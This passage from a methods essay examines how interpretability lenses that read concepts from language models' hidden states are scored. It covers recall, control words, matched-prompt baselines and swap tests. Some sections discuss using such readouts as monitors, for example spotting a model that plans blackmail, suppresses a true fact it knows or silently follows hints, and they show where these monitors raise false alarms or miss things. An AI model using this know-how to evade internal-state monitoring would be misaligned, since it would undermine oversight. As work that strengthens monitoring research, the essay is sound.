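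The effect on the score is easy to write down. Suppose the model computes the expected concept on a share c of the prompts. The lens lists the concept on a share R of those prompts, which is its true recall, and on a share F of the others, which is a false-positive rate. Then

measured recall = c · R + (1 − c) · F

Here are two lenses tested on the same prompts, with c at 80%:

| | True recall (R) | False-positive rate (F) | Measured recall |
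|---|---|---|---|
| **Lens 1** | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| **Lens 2** | 65% | 50% | 62% |

Both scores are below the lenses' true recall, which happens whenever a lens lists a concept more often when it is present than when it is absent. The scores can also rank lenses in the wrong order, even when all the lenses are tested on the same prompts. Lens 2 scores higher here despite its lower recall, because it gets more credit on the prompts where the model never computed the concept.

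A partial remedy is to discard prompts that the model gets wrong. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* does this for its two-step and multilingual questions. A model that can't connect sushi with Japan will usually get the capital wrong too, so the filter raises c. It can't raise c to 100%, because a model may have memorised the answer or reached it by a shortcut. It also leaves each model with its own set of questions, which makes recall harder to compare between models. The filter can't be used on prompts that have no correct answer, such as a passage that hints at a theme.

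When the lens does not find a concept, a probe can sometimes help show whether the hidden state contains it. If a probe finds "France" where the lens does not, the information is probably there and the lens missed it. But the probe might have learned to infer "France" from "champagne" itself, so this test needs the controls described in the previous section.

### Six sets of prompts

Gurnee and colleagues chose prompts whose intermediate concept is a single token, and picked one position in each prompt to look for it. The table gives an example of each kind of prompt and their results. The arithmetic example is Nanda's, and the others come from the R-lens's developers, who wrote their own versions of five of the prompt sets.

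| Kind of prompt | Example | Expected concept | Jacobian lens's lead over the logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-step question** | The colour of the fourth planet from the Sun | Mars | Modest | Below both |
| **Association** | A woman can't shop without strangers filming her | fame | Modest | Recovers almost nothing |
| **Multilingual** | "Lo opuesto de 'grande' es" (the opposite of "big" is) | small | Substantial | Below both |
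| **Order of operations** | (3 + 4) × 2 | seven | Substantial | Below both |
| **Poetry** | A line about a wagging tail that ends in "fog" | dog | Substantial | Recovers almost nothing |
| **Misspelling** | "our favorite resturant" | restaurant | Substantial | Below both |

The tuned lens did worst on the two sets where the next token is only a full stop or a line break, which is consistent with its tendency to predict the model's final output from earlier layers.

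The underlying measure is pass@k, the share of expected concepts that appear among the top k tokens at any layer. Gurnee and colleagues plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

This area has a simple meaning for a single concept. Let r be the best rank that the concept reaches at any layer, and K the largest k on the plot. The concept counts as missing until k reaches r and as found from then on, so its area is

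score = 1 − log r / log K

or zero if r is larger than K. If K is 1,000, a best rank of 1 scores 1, a best rank of 10 scores 0.67, and a best rank of 100 scores 0.33. Falling from first to tenth place costs as much as falling from tenth to hundredth.

The score for a set is the average over its concepts, so very different lenses can score the same. Suppose one lens ranks half of the concepts first and the other half beyond rank 1,000, while another ranks every concept at about 32. Both score 0.5. Someone who reads the top ten tokens would see half of the concepts with the first lens and none with the second, so pass@k at the k people will use is more informative than the area.

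Neither measure penalises a lens for the other words on its list. If a lens put the names of all eight planets in its top ten whenever a prompt mentioned a planet, its pass@10 would be 100% on questions about any planet, but its list would not show which planet the model was representing. The lens would lose some area because it could not rank every planet first, but it would lose just as much if commas took the places of the planets ranked above "Mars".

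Poor recall is unlikely to come from fitting the lens on too little text. Ten passages were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the other two, and Nanda notes that fitting on even one passage works reasonably well.

The restriction to single tokens matters more. Gurnee and colleagues ran a further test on 126 two-step questions whose hidden concepts, such as "photosynthesis", were one to four tokens long, and counted how often each concept appeared in the top ten. The Jacobian lens did well on single tokens, but its recall dropped sharply as the concepts got longer, and averaging its scores over a word's tokens did not help. Recall measured on single-token concepts therefore overestimates the recall of a monitor that also has to find longer ones.

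Their separate lens for multi-token words, the template lens, covers about 12,700 words and had roughly the same recall at every length. But a small set of words ranked near the top on a large share of transcripts where they seemed irrelevant, a problem the recall test alone would not have revealed. The researchers deleted those words from the vocabulary.

The sets are also small. The original two-step set has 50 hidden concepts. If a lens recovers 40 of them, its recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. Testing two lenses on the same questions makes the comparison more precise than this interval suggests, but a modest lead on a set of 50 could still depend on a few questions.

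### Combining layers and positions

The score above uses a concept's best rank across the layers read. Reading more layers can therefore raise recall but never lower it, even if the additional layers contain only noise.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tested whether short prose summaries of the Jacobian lens's tokens named the expected concept. Reading several layers between 36 and 50 instead of layer 42 alone raised the share that did from 10.8% to 15.7% on the association prompts, and from 20.7% to 41.3% on the two-step questions. Some of this increase is surely real, because a model may represent "Mars" at layer 38 but no longer at layer 42. The rest may be chance hits, which become more common with more layers and positions. Separating the two requires prompts on which the concept is absent.

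Output length has a similar effect. The paper's own method generates texts that strongly activate a given direction and then looks for what they have in common. It named 28.4% of the association concepts. A method that writes explanations about four times as long named more, but longer explanations also have more chances to include the right word.

Researchers can at least choose the layers before seeing which ones work. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* chose a band of layers for each model from the geometry of the lens and its behaviour on separate text, before looking at the ranks of any expected concept. For Llama-3.3-70B, the band was layers 34 to 75 of 80. This avoids fitting the band to the results, but taking the best rank across 42 layers still gives an advantage. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) reused the six sets on three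 open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and reported the median of each concept's best rank within a band. The median is robust to a few extreme ranks, but it would be the same whether the worst-ranked third of the concepts ranked 50th or 50,000th.

Taking the best layer is only one way to combine the readouts. The R-lens's developers averaged over layers, so a lens scores higher if it finds the concept in earlier layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* uses a third measure, the intermediate-concept recall rate, which counts at how many combinations of layer and prompt position the top ten tokens contain the concept.

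Despite its name, this measure is a count and not a rate. Here is how the three scores would treat three lenses that all find the same concept, in a model with 20 layers and a prompt with 10 positions:

| | Lens A | Lens B | Lens C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the top ten contain the concept** | 1 layer at the last position | 10 layers at the last position | 5 layers at each of 8 positions, including the last |
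| **Any layer, last position** | Found | Found | Found |
| **Share of layers, last position** | 5% | 50% | 25% |
| **Cells in the whole grid** | 1 | 10 | 40 |

The lenses tie on the first score, B does best on the second, and C does best on the third. Longer prompts and deeper models also have more cells, so raw counts can't be compared between models or sets of prompts.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* used the count to test a change to the Jacobian lens on Qwen3-8B. Instead of averaging over all pairs of positions, the changed version keeps only the pairs with the largest effects. These are the average numbers of cells, with all versions fitted on the same 200 examples:

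| Kind of prompt | All pairs | Strongest 20% | Strongest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-step question** | 16.58 | 16.35 | 13.26 |
| **Association** | 4.70 | 6.36 | 4.28 |
| **Multilingual** | 40.07 | 48.40 | 31.56 |
| **Order of operations** | 12.82 | 17.36 | 11.82 |
| **Poetry** | 19.54 | 21.13 | 18.96 |
| **Misspelling** | 14.40 | 19.03 | 15.73 |

Keeping the strongest 20% increased the count on five of the six sets, and by nearly a fifth on average. Keeping only the strongest 1% lowered the count on all sets except the misspellings.

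*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) summarises this result as better recall on five of six tasks, but the counts don't establish that. Suppose one lens finds the concept on all ten prompts of a set, in 20 cells each, and another finds it on only five, in 44 cells each. The second lens has a higher average count, 22 against 20, but half the recall. The filtered lens may well find more concepts, but to show this the paper would need to report the share of prompts on which each lens finds the concept in at least one cell, or at a position chosen in advance.

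Counting every position can also reward false alarms. In a question about "the planet fourth from the Sun", the model processes "planet" before it reads "fourth". If the lens lists "Mars" at "planet", that can't be the result of a computation that needs the later words. At best the model is guessing, and the lens may just be listing a word related to "planet". The count treats this appearance of "Mars" the same as one at the end of the question. Gurnee and colleagues avoid the problem by reading a single position, but they miss the concept when the model stores it somewhere else.

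### Testing whether the model uses the concept

These scores all count a concept as found if the lens lists it, even if it doesn't affect the model's answer. To test whether the model uses the concept, researchers change the hidden state along the lens's direction for that concept and check whether the output changes.

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared decoders this way before the Jacobian lens existed, including the logit lens, the tuned lens, linear probes and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands, which people or language models then have to label.

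Bhalla and colleagues put all four methods into one framework. An encoder turns the hidden state into scores for interpretable features, the researchers edit a score, and a decoder turns the edited scores back into a hidden state. Sparse autoencoders already have an encoder and a decoder. For the two lenses, the researchers used an approximate inverse of the matrix that produces the token scores as the decoder. For probes, they added a multiple of the learned weights to the hidden state.

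The test covered ten topics, such as "coffee" and "yoga", and 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favourite joke. An edit succeeded if the model then mentioned the topic. On four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama3-8b, the two lenses generally succeeded more often than sparse autoencoders or probes for an edit of the same size. With every method, larger edits made the text repetitive. Asking the model to talk about the topic gave more coherent text than any of these methods.

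Every probe classified held-out sentences with 100% accuracy, which means perfect recall and no false alarms on those sentences. Yet editing along a probe's direction often had little effect on the model's output. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations in the training sentences. Another possible cause is that a probe's weights point away from the concept to cancel noise, as in the example in the previous section.

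However, the test favoured the lenses, because a lens's direction for "coffee" comes from the part of the model that makes it write "coffee", and success meant writing that word. The researchers also put the topic into the hidden state themselves, so the test doesn't show whether a lens would find a concept that the model computed on its own.

Gurnee and colleagues' two tests come closer to this, because they start from concepts that the model should already be computing. In the first, called ablation, they removed the hidden state's component along the lens's direction v for the expected concept:

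new h = h − (v · h / v · v) · v

If v is (1, 0) and h is (3, 2), the new hidden state is (0, 2). This is the removal test described earlier, in which removing the Jacobian lens's directions had about twice the effect of removing the other lenses' directions.

An ablation can change the output even when the model never used the concept being removed. If the direction for "Mars" also carries information about grammar, for example, removing it will disturb the output anyway. In the second test, the swap, the researchers exchanged the amounts of two concepts in the hidden state, such as giving "Neptune" the amount that "Mars" had and the reverse. They counted a success only if the model's top answer changed to the one that fits the new concept, here from "red" to "blue". This test is harder to pass by accident, because general damage to the hidden state would rarely produce that particular answer.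 Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions succeeded substantially more often than swaps along those of the logit lens or the tuned lens, in models of three sizes.

A swap can succeed even if the model never used "France" as a step. If the directions for "France" and "Paris" are similar, swapping "France" for "Italy" also replaces some "Paris" with "Rome", which would change the answer directly. Researchers can test this by swapping the answers themselves. If the original swap worked only by changing the answer, swapping "Paris" for "Rome" should work at least as well as swapping the countries. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the hidden step worked much better in the middle layers of their model. This result is Nanda's main reason for doubting that the model relies only on a general idea of Frenchness.

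Swaps could therefore also improve the ground truth for recall. Researchers could keep only the prompts on which a swap changes the answer as expected, since the model probably uses the concept on those prompts. They should not find the swap direction with the lens they are testing, because this would select the prompts on which that lens works. They could instead use a difference between average hidden states. Gurnee and colleagues used such differences as a check on multi-step arithmetic, and the swaps worked in the same layers as those based on the Jacobian lens.

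The filter would leave out some prompts on which the model does use the concept, because a swap can still fail if the model holds a second copy of the information elsewhere or if the lens's direction is slightly off. Nanda expects errors in the direction to matter more for interventions than for reading, since an intervention adds the error to the hidden state.

Like pass@k, both tests also cover only the word that the researchers expected. They use the direction for that word and leave the other nine words in the top ten untested. If those words include "Venus" and "orbit", a successful swap for "Mars" does not show whether the model was using them too.

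### Results on open models

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports the most negative result. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 layers in the next size up. However, the main score measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token, and the Jacobian lens also did worst at predicting that token in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison.

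A second score in the same test is harder to dismiss. It measured how well each lens predicted the tokens one to five places ahead, which the Jacobian lens should do well because it includes effects on later outputs. At layer 9 of the smallest model, the Jacobian lens scored 8 to 9 nats worse than the logit lens at every distance, a factor of several thousand in probability. Fitting the lens on more text didn't help. Skipping the first 32 positions of each passage improved its typical rank in early layers about twentyfold, but it still did worse than the logit lens at every layer.

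Upcoming words in ordinary text are not hidden concepts, so neither score measures recall in the sense used here. Recall would also be hard to measure on GPT-2, because the model answers few two-step questions correctly. That leaves few prompts where we could be confident that the hidden step took place.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated the recall tests on Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted the Jacobian lens on 25 passages and wrote new prompts suited to the model. They scored reading by the harmonic mean of the expected concept's rank, and swaps by the change in the probability of the new correct answer. They compared the results with those from the logit lens and from reading or swapping the answer itself.

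| Kind of prompt | Result | Nanda's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| **Multilingual** | Replicated for both reading and swaps | |
| **Misspelling** | Replicated | |
| **Association** | Poor scores | A success, because related words ranked much higher |
| **Two-step question** | Swaps had a weak effect, and swapping the answer always worked better | Questions too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris |
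| **Poetry** | Failed | Possibly an error in the experiment or a weaker model |
| **Arithmetic** | Failed | Possibly an error in the experiment or a weaker model |

Two clear successes out of six is a weaker result than Nanda's verdict that the core claims replicated would suggest, although that verdict also rests on other experiments. The two-step questions matter most because they are the standard example of hidden reasoning. Since swapping the answer always worked better, the alternative explanation could still be correct for these prompts. Nanda's interpretation is plausible, and harder questions would test it.

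The association result depends heavily on which words count as correct. The test accepted only one word per passage, which is probably too strict. A lens that listed "celebrity" instead of the expected "fame" got no credit. But accepting related words after looking at the readouts makes it easier to find a success in any list, including one from a prompt with a different theme. Researchers can avoid both problems by writing the list of acceptable words before they run the lens.

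The best ranks dominate the harmonic mean. If a lens ranks every concept second, the harmonic mean is 2. If it ranks half of them first and half at 1,000, the harmonic mean is still almost exactly 2. A good score may therefore hide many complete misses. Pass@10 would be 100% in the first case and 50% in the second.

The widest comparison on open models is between the Jacobian lens and the R-lens. As reported earlier, the R-lens had higher recall on every model except the smallest of each architecture. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the collection of fitted lenses, covers eight models with 4 billion to about 280 billion parameters. For each model, the developers fitted both lenses on 25 passages with the same settings, so differences in fitting text can't explain the R-lens's lead. Blank published this collection and also worked on the Qwen replication, so the teams behind the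 two sets of results overlap.

The comparison was less even on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their components. The developers tried several variants of the R-lens on these models and kept the one that gave the best readouts, but they used only the standard form of the Jacobian lens. The R-lens had its largest lead on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If the developers chose the variant on the same prompts they used for the final comparison, some of that lead comes from the selection. The selection is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the R-lens also led on larger models where the developers had used only the standard rules, and it had no lead on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B even after the selection.

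## Irrelevant-word and matched-prompt baselines

The recall tests credit a lens whenever the expected word appears. A hit means less if words often appear when they have nothing to do with the prompt.

Suppose a lens filled its lists completely at random. With 25 layers and 100 positions, it would produce 2,500 lists of ten tokens. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, any one word has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being in each list:

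expected hits = 2,500 × 1/5,000 = 0.5

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^2,500 ≈ 39%

Someone who watches for 20 such words should expect 10 hits per prompt and will almost never see zero. A single position chosen in advance has only 25 lists, so the chance of a hit falls to 0.5% for one word and about 10% for 20 words. A hit there is therefore much stronger evidence than a hit found somewhere in a long transcript.

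In real readouts, unlike random ones, neighbouring layers give similar lists, so hits come in runs. If each appearance of a word lasts five layers, the 0.5 expected hits come from only 0.1 expected appearances, and the chance of seeing the word at all is about 10% instead of 39%.

The other difference is that lenses favour some tokens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found a correlation of 0.66 between the fixed amount that GPT-2 adds to each token's score and the logarithm of the token's frequency. Nanda suggests that likelier tokens may also have longer rows in the unembedding matrix, so their scores vary more. If scores follow a bell curve, a token needs a score about 3.5 standard deviations above average to enter the top ten of 50,000. A token whose scores vary 20% more than the others' gets there about eight times as often, which gives it four expected hits in 2,500 lists instead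 of 0.5.

No formula covers both effects, so researchers have to measure the baseline. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while it copied an unrelated sentence. Where one concept was in the top ten, the other was there too 46% of the time. For the baseline, they took the second concept's readout from a different prompt, where it was the only thing to concentrate on, and the overlap was 53%. The two concepts therefore appeared together no more often than separate prompts would predict, although the 46% alone would suggest that each made the other more likely to appear. A concept and the answer to a sum overlapped 9% of the time, against a baseline of 29%, so in that case one did tend to be absent where the other was present.

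### Choosing control words

One way to measure the baseline is to count control words, which are words that the lens should not list on the test prompts. They can be more or less similar to the target. The following invented results are for 100 questions whose hidden step is Mars, with one control word of each kind:

| Kind of word | Example | Questions on which the lens lists it | 95% interval | Lead of "Mars" |
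|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | "Mars" | 62 | 52–71% | |
| **Random** | "invoice" | 1 | 0.2–5% | 61 points |
| **Matched on frequency and tokenisation** | "Cuba" | 6 | 3–12% | 56 points |
| **Same category** | "Venus" | 27 | 19–36% | 35 points |
| **Close associate** | "orbit" | 58 | 48–67% | 4 points |

The same lens on the same questions leads by 61 points or by 4, depending on the control.

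A random-word baseline corrects for the size of the search but for little else. Many tokens in a vocabulary are word fragments or pieces of computer code. The lens may almost never list these tokens in the layers where it works well, so they are easy to beat.

A matched control word has about the same frequency as the target and the same form, for example a single capitalised token with a leading space. It corrects for the lens's bias toward common tokens. Frequency in text is only a proxy for this bias. Researchers can match more directly by running the lens on ordinary text and choosing control words that it lists about as often as the target.

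Neither kind tests whether the lens can distinguish Mars from astronomy in general. If the hidden state encoded only the topic of planets, "Mars" would still easily outrank "invoice" and "Cuba". "Venus" is a fairer comparison because the topic raises the ranks of both words.

A model may really represent control words that are close to the target. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think of a sport and then name it, the lens's ranking of candidate answers was typically highly correlated with the ranking by the model's own scores. A sport in second place was a real runner-up, so counting it as a false alarm would be wrong. They also had a model read lists of related words, and most of each family appeared in the readouts early on, including words the model had not yet reached. When a model silently counted a line of 40 characters, the readout contained "forty" but also 39, 41, 43,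 "thirty" and "fifty". Some of these may reflect the model's uncertainty about the count.

The hit rate for close associates is therefore a poor estimate of the false-positive rate. It measures how finely the readout distinguishes between concepts, which matters more for some uses than others. A monitor that only has to flag conversations about weapons still works if it confuses "bomb" with "explosive", but a reader who wants to know which planet the model is representing needs a readout that can tell "Mars" from "Venus".

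A high recall figure can be hard to interpret without a same-category control. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, on prompts that contained a false claim, such as a painting credited to the wrong artist. The model gave a false answer on 29 prompts. The true name was still in the Jacobian lens's top ten on 25 of these, and in the logit lens's top ten on 21. They conclude that the model knew the truth and suppressed it.

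A probe raised false alarms on four or five of 20 prompts whose claim was true, depending on the layer. The entries for the lenses are blank because a lens gives a rank, not a decision. But "in the top ten" is a decision, and the figure of 25 is based on it. The 20 prompts would have been poor controls for the lens anyway because they contain the true name. A better control would be the name of another artist whom the prompt doesn't mention.

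This control may well have mattered. On a question about the Mona Lisa, the lens listed competing painters at 16% of the model's depth, which was also the median depth at which the true name first entered the top ten. Some of the early hits may therefore mean only that the lens was listing famous painters. The best evidence against this explanation is that the model gave the right answer in 11 of the 25 cases when the researchers removed the direction for the false name, while removing a random direction never had this effect. This supports the conclusion for those 11 cases but leaves the other 14 unresolved.

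Same-category words are useful controls for interventions too. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model sentences that implied a concept, such as France, and asked it to name a different country. Removing the direction for "France" in the earlier layers of the range where the lens works well made the model wrongly say "France" about five times as often. Removing an equal amount of another concept from the same category had a significantly smaller effect, so general damage to the hidden state can't explain the result.

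### Concepts that share a first token

Concepts that span several tokens need their own control. A lens that lists "black" has found the first token of both "black hole" and "black coffee". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* introduces the Concept Lens, which is meant to distinguish between such concepts.

The method first takes tokens from another lens's readout and has the model extend each into a phrase, using the original prompt as a guide. On a prompt about an object whose gravity traps light, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, and the model extended it to "black hole". The method then finds a direction for each phrase by putting it in a fixed prompt with an instruction to remember it, adding a sentence about Paris, and averaging the hidden states over that sentence after subtracting their usual values. Finally, it ranks phrases and ordinary tokens together by how well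 their directions match the hidden state under inspection.

On 2,400 prompts, the hidden concept ranked in the top ten at one or more of the middle layers 37% of the time when the Jacobian lens supplied the first tokens and 55% of the time when the R-lens did, averaged over five models. The researchers calculated that a completely random ranking would achieve this at most 0.08% of the time. A random ranking is even easier to beat than a baseline of random words, because it ignores the method's preference for some phrases over others.

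The test with shared first tokens is much harder. The researchers found 37 pairs of prompts whose hidden concepts begin with the same token. A pair counts as correct only if each prompt's hidden state matches its own concept better than the other prompt's. They compared the Concept Lens with three simpler ways of getting a direction for a phrase:

| Model | Concept Lens | Average of the phrase's tokens | Concept Lens directions assigned to the wrong phrases | First token only |
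|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 22 of 37 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 26 of 37 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 19 of 37 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column are guaranteed because both concepts have the same first token, so their scores always tie, and a tie counts as a failure. The first token therefore serves as a check on the design rather than as a competing method.

The average of the tokens is the main baseline to beat because it uses every word of the phrase. The Concept Lens clearly beats it on Gemma and Qwen. On Llama, it leads by four pairs, which is a small margin for a sample of 37 because the 95% interval for 22 correct pairs runs from 44% to 74%.

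The wrongly assigned directions got fewer pairs right than the nine or so expected from independent guessing. This can happen because a direction unrelated to either phrase tends to favour the same phrase on both prompts, so it gets the pair wrong.

On two larger models, the Concept Lens got 26 and 25 of the 37 pairs right. For these models, the paper gives results for the average of the tokens only on the pairs that the Concept Lens got right, and the average got 14 of those 26 and 17 of those 25. These figures can't show which method is better, because they leave out any pairs that only the average got right.

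### Keeping the word and changing the prompt

Control words have a weakness that careful matching reduces but doesn't remove, which is that the lens may simply favour one word over another. A prompt control avoids this by counting the same word on matched prompts. Here are the earlier results for "Mars" and "Venus", with invented results for 100 Venus questions added:

| | Mars questions | Venus questions |
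|---|---|---|
| **"Mars" listed** | 62 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| **"Venus" listed** | 27 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

"Mars" leads "Venus" by 35 points on the Mars questions, but it also leads by 10 points on the Venus questions, so part of that lead comes from a general bias toward the word. Switching to the matching question raises "Mars" by 22 points and "Venus" by only 3. The lens is therefore somewhat selective for Mars and hardly selective for Venus, which the left column alone could not have shown.

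The Concept Lens's developers did something similar. They kept the list of candidate phrases and their directions fixed, and replaced the hidden state with one from a partner prompt that asks for the same kind of fact about a different concept. The middle columns give the share of prompts on which the original concept ranked in the top ten, at one layer per model:

| Model | Pairs | Own hidden state | Partner's hidden state | Pairs with both preferences correct |
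|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 204 | 71.1% | 0.7% | 96.6% |
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 131 | 87.0% | 3.8% | 98.5% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 124 | 64.9% | 10.1% | 85.5% |
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | 98 | 68.9% | 3.6% | 95.9% |
| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 204 | 60.5% | 3.9% | 89.7% |

This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the hidden state. It also shows that a random baseline can be misleading. Qwen3-14B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so a random ranking would put the concept in the top ten at one layer about 0.007% of the time. The measured rate on partner prompts was 10.1%, more than a thousand times the random rate.

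The rates apply only to pairs for which the method had already proposed both concepts, which make up between 8% and 17% of the benchmark's 1,200 pairs. The rates may be worse for the other pairs.

The two prompts in a pair also contain different words. One describes gravity and trapped light, and the other describes something else, so a decoder could pass the test by picking up the wording, even if the model took no hidden step. A text-only baseline, which uses the prompt but not the hidden state, helps to check for this. It ranks phrases by how likely the model is to write them after the prompt. On concepts that the model had proposed from the text alone, the baseline put the right one in the top ten on 71% to 88% of prompts, compared with 85% to 98% for the Concept Lens. On three of the five models, the gap was between 2 and 4 points. The Concept Lens was also scored on its best rank over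 many layers, while the baseline had only one ranking.

A reader's comment on *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes an informal test with both kinds of control, on a model that silently followed hints in its prompts. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, against 0.690 for a classifier that used only the text's words, a smaller lead than the commenter had required in advance. The commenter then removed the hints but kept the labels from the hinted versions, so a lens that responds only to hint-following should score at chance. It scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659, which the commenter calls chance. If chance is 0.5 on this score, as it is for AUROC, the interval excludes it, and the lens was probably picking up something about the questions themselves.

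Davide and Collovà combined word and prompt controls in a single score. They wrote 124 pairs of prompts that differ in a few words, one risky and one harmless. For each prompt, they took the highest score among words that signal compliance and subtracted the highest score among words that signal caution. They then subtracted the harmless prompt's result from the risky prompt's:

| | Compliance word | Caution word | Difference |
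|---|---|---|---|
| **Risky prompt** | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| **Harmless prompt** | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| **Risky minus harmless** | | | −2.5 |

If the lens adds 2 points to the caution word everywhere, both differences fall by 2 and the final score stays the same. Four of 12 kinds of risk showed a significant lean towards caution, and two remained significant after correcting for 12 tests.

Although the prompts in each pair were worded almost identically, in 23 pairs the model refused the harmless prompt because it lacked information, for example a screenplay it could not open. Davide and Collovà call these pairs defective and exclude them from their main behavioural figure, but their lens analysis covers all 124 pairs. These refusals could raise caution words on the harmless side and hide a real difference.

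### Instructions and mentions

Gurnee and colleagues varied the prompt in a more controlled way. They told their model to copy a fixed sentence, "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall", while keeping something unrelated in mind. They then applied the lens to the copied words. When the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits, "orange" ranked first in the middle of "crookedly" across a range of layers. When it was told to work out 3² − 2, the readout showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

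They tested five conditions, four of them in five to eight different wordings, and counted a hit if the target ranked first at any layer and position. The results for concepts and sums were:

| Condition | What the prompt adds | How often the target ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| **No instruction** | Nothing about the target | Almost never |
| **Mention** | Names the target but asks for nothing | On most trials |
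| **Focus** | Tells the model to concentrate on it | Slightly more often than after a mention |
| **Don't think** | Forbids thinking about it | About as often as after a mention |
| **Ignore** | Calls it irrelevant to the task | Well below a mention, but above no instruction |

Without an instruction, the hit rate was close to zero even though the search covered many layers and positions. Neither the copied sentence nor a general preference for the target word therefore explains the hits. From this baseline alone, we might conclude that the model deliberately holds a concept in mind when told to.

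The mention condition weakens that conclusion. Merely mentioning the target produced most of the effect, so a hit under "concentrate on citrus fruits" is mainly evidence that the target was named in the prompt. The comparison between the ignore and mention conditions is the clearest evidence that instructions matter. Both prompts name the target, but it appeared much less often when it was described as irrelevant.

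If a prompt mentions a concept, a later hit for that concept correctly indicates that it is present, but the hit is a false alarm if a monitor treats it as a sign that the model is planning something. An email that mentions blackmail could put related words in the readout whether or not the model intends to blackmail anyone. The right control is a transcript that mentions blackmail just as often but gives the model no reason to attempt it.

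The model's own reply can have the same effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts words related to falsity in Jacobian-lens readouts, averaged over the tokens of a reply. An ordinary model that disputes a false statement may write words like "false", which would then appear in the readout. To avoid this, the researchers had an ordinary model read a reply that another model had written as if the statement were true. Falsity words still appeared well above a baseline with no statement. The readouts did not reveal such disbelief in a model that had been given the false fact in its prompt. The ordinary model's result is a positive control for that finding, because it shows that the lens can detect disbelief on this kind of text. A true statement would be a closer control than no statement, since it would show whether the words appear in response to falsity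 or to any factual claim.

### The same text under two questions

The most closely matched prompt control keeps the text identical at every position the researchers decode. Gurnee and colleagues placed one of two questions before the same passage. One asked for the next word, and the other asked for a property of the passage, such as its tense. The researchers then counted the positions in the passage where the property's name was among the top ten tokens.

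"Adjective" appeared at three positions when the model had to name the next word's part of speech, but at none when it had to predict the word itself. "Past" appeared only when the model was asked when the events took place. Four other properties (British or American spelling, formality, grammatical number and tone) had several hits when the model was asked about them and few or none when it had to predict the next word.

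The words, their order and the number of lists are the same in both conditions, so none of them can explain the difference. The question could explain it in two ways. The model may work out the property's name while it reads, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest, or a question about parts of speech may prime every part of speech, as a mention does. Counting "noun" and "verb" at the same positions would help separate these explanations. If their counts rose as much as the count for "adjective", the question would only have primed the category.

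The property is also present in the first question. The model continued the British passage with "colour" and produced an adjective where the grammar needed one, so it was using the property even when the lens didn't list its name. Treating these prompts as negatives would count the missing name as a correct rejection, when it is closer to a miss.

A related experiment separates the content of the text from what the model is asked to imagine. Gurnee and colleagues showed a model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The name of the imagined property typically rose in the readout by several standard deviations. They also tested for the real property with a probe that excluded the part of the hidden state that the lens reads. The instruction moved this probe by at most about one standard deviation, while real examples moved it by three to six. The lens can therefore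 list "python" because the model is imagining Python, even though the code is JavaScript.

The lens did not always list the word on real examples. A sentence in the past tense moved the probe by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. Without the real examples, a reader might mistake a low rate on control text for selectivity when the lens rarely lists the word on any text.

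### Reporting a baseline

A baseline's quality depends on the choice of controls, so a report should identify who or what chose them and when. Choosing controls after seeing the readouts can make a lens look good or bad, because every list contains some words the lens ranks low and some it ranks high. Writing down the control words before running the lens avoids this, as does drawing them at random from a list that meets fixed criteria.

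The same goes for layers. The test with shared first tokens used one layer per model, chosen because the Concept Lens had given a clear signal at that layer in earlier readouts. The simpler methods might have done better at another layer.

The report should also give the number of words, layers and positions searched, and the length of each list. "The word appeared in the top ten" could describe a search of 25 lists or 2,500. Test and control prompts need the same number of positions, or the longer ones will have more chances of a hit.

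Each kind of control needs its own rate and interval. In the earlier table, the average rate over "invoice", "Cuba", "Venus" and "orbit" is 23%, which is not representative of any of them. A rate of zero also needs an interval, since no hits on 50 control prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

Intervals should be based on the number of independent cases. A word that stays in the list for ten layers at three positions gives 30 hits but is one event on one prompt. Prompts can also be related. Davide and Collovà tested 25 facts in five wordings each, and rightly paired their comparisons between wordings by fact. But they calculated their interval for the 25 hits in 29 errors, 69% to 95%, as if the errors were independent, although they come from at most 25 facts. The real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. The label shuffling described earlier must also account for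 these groups.

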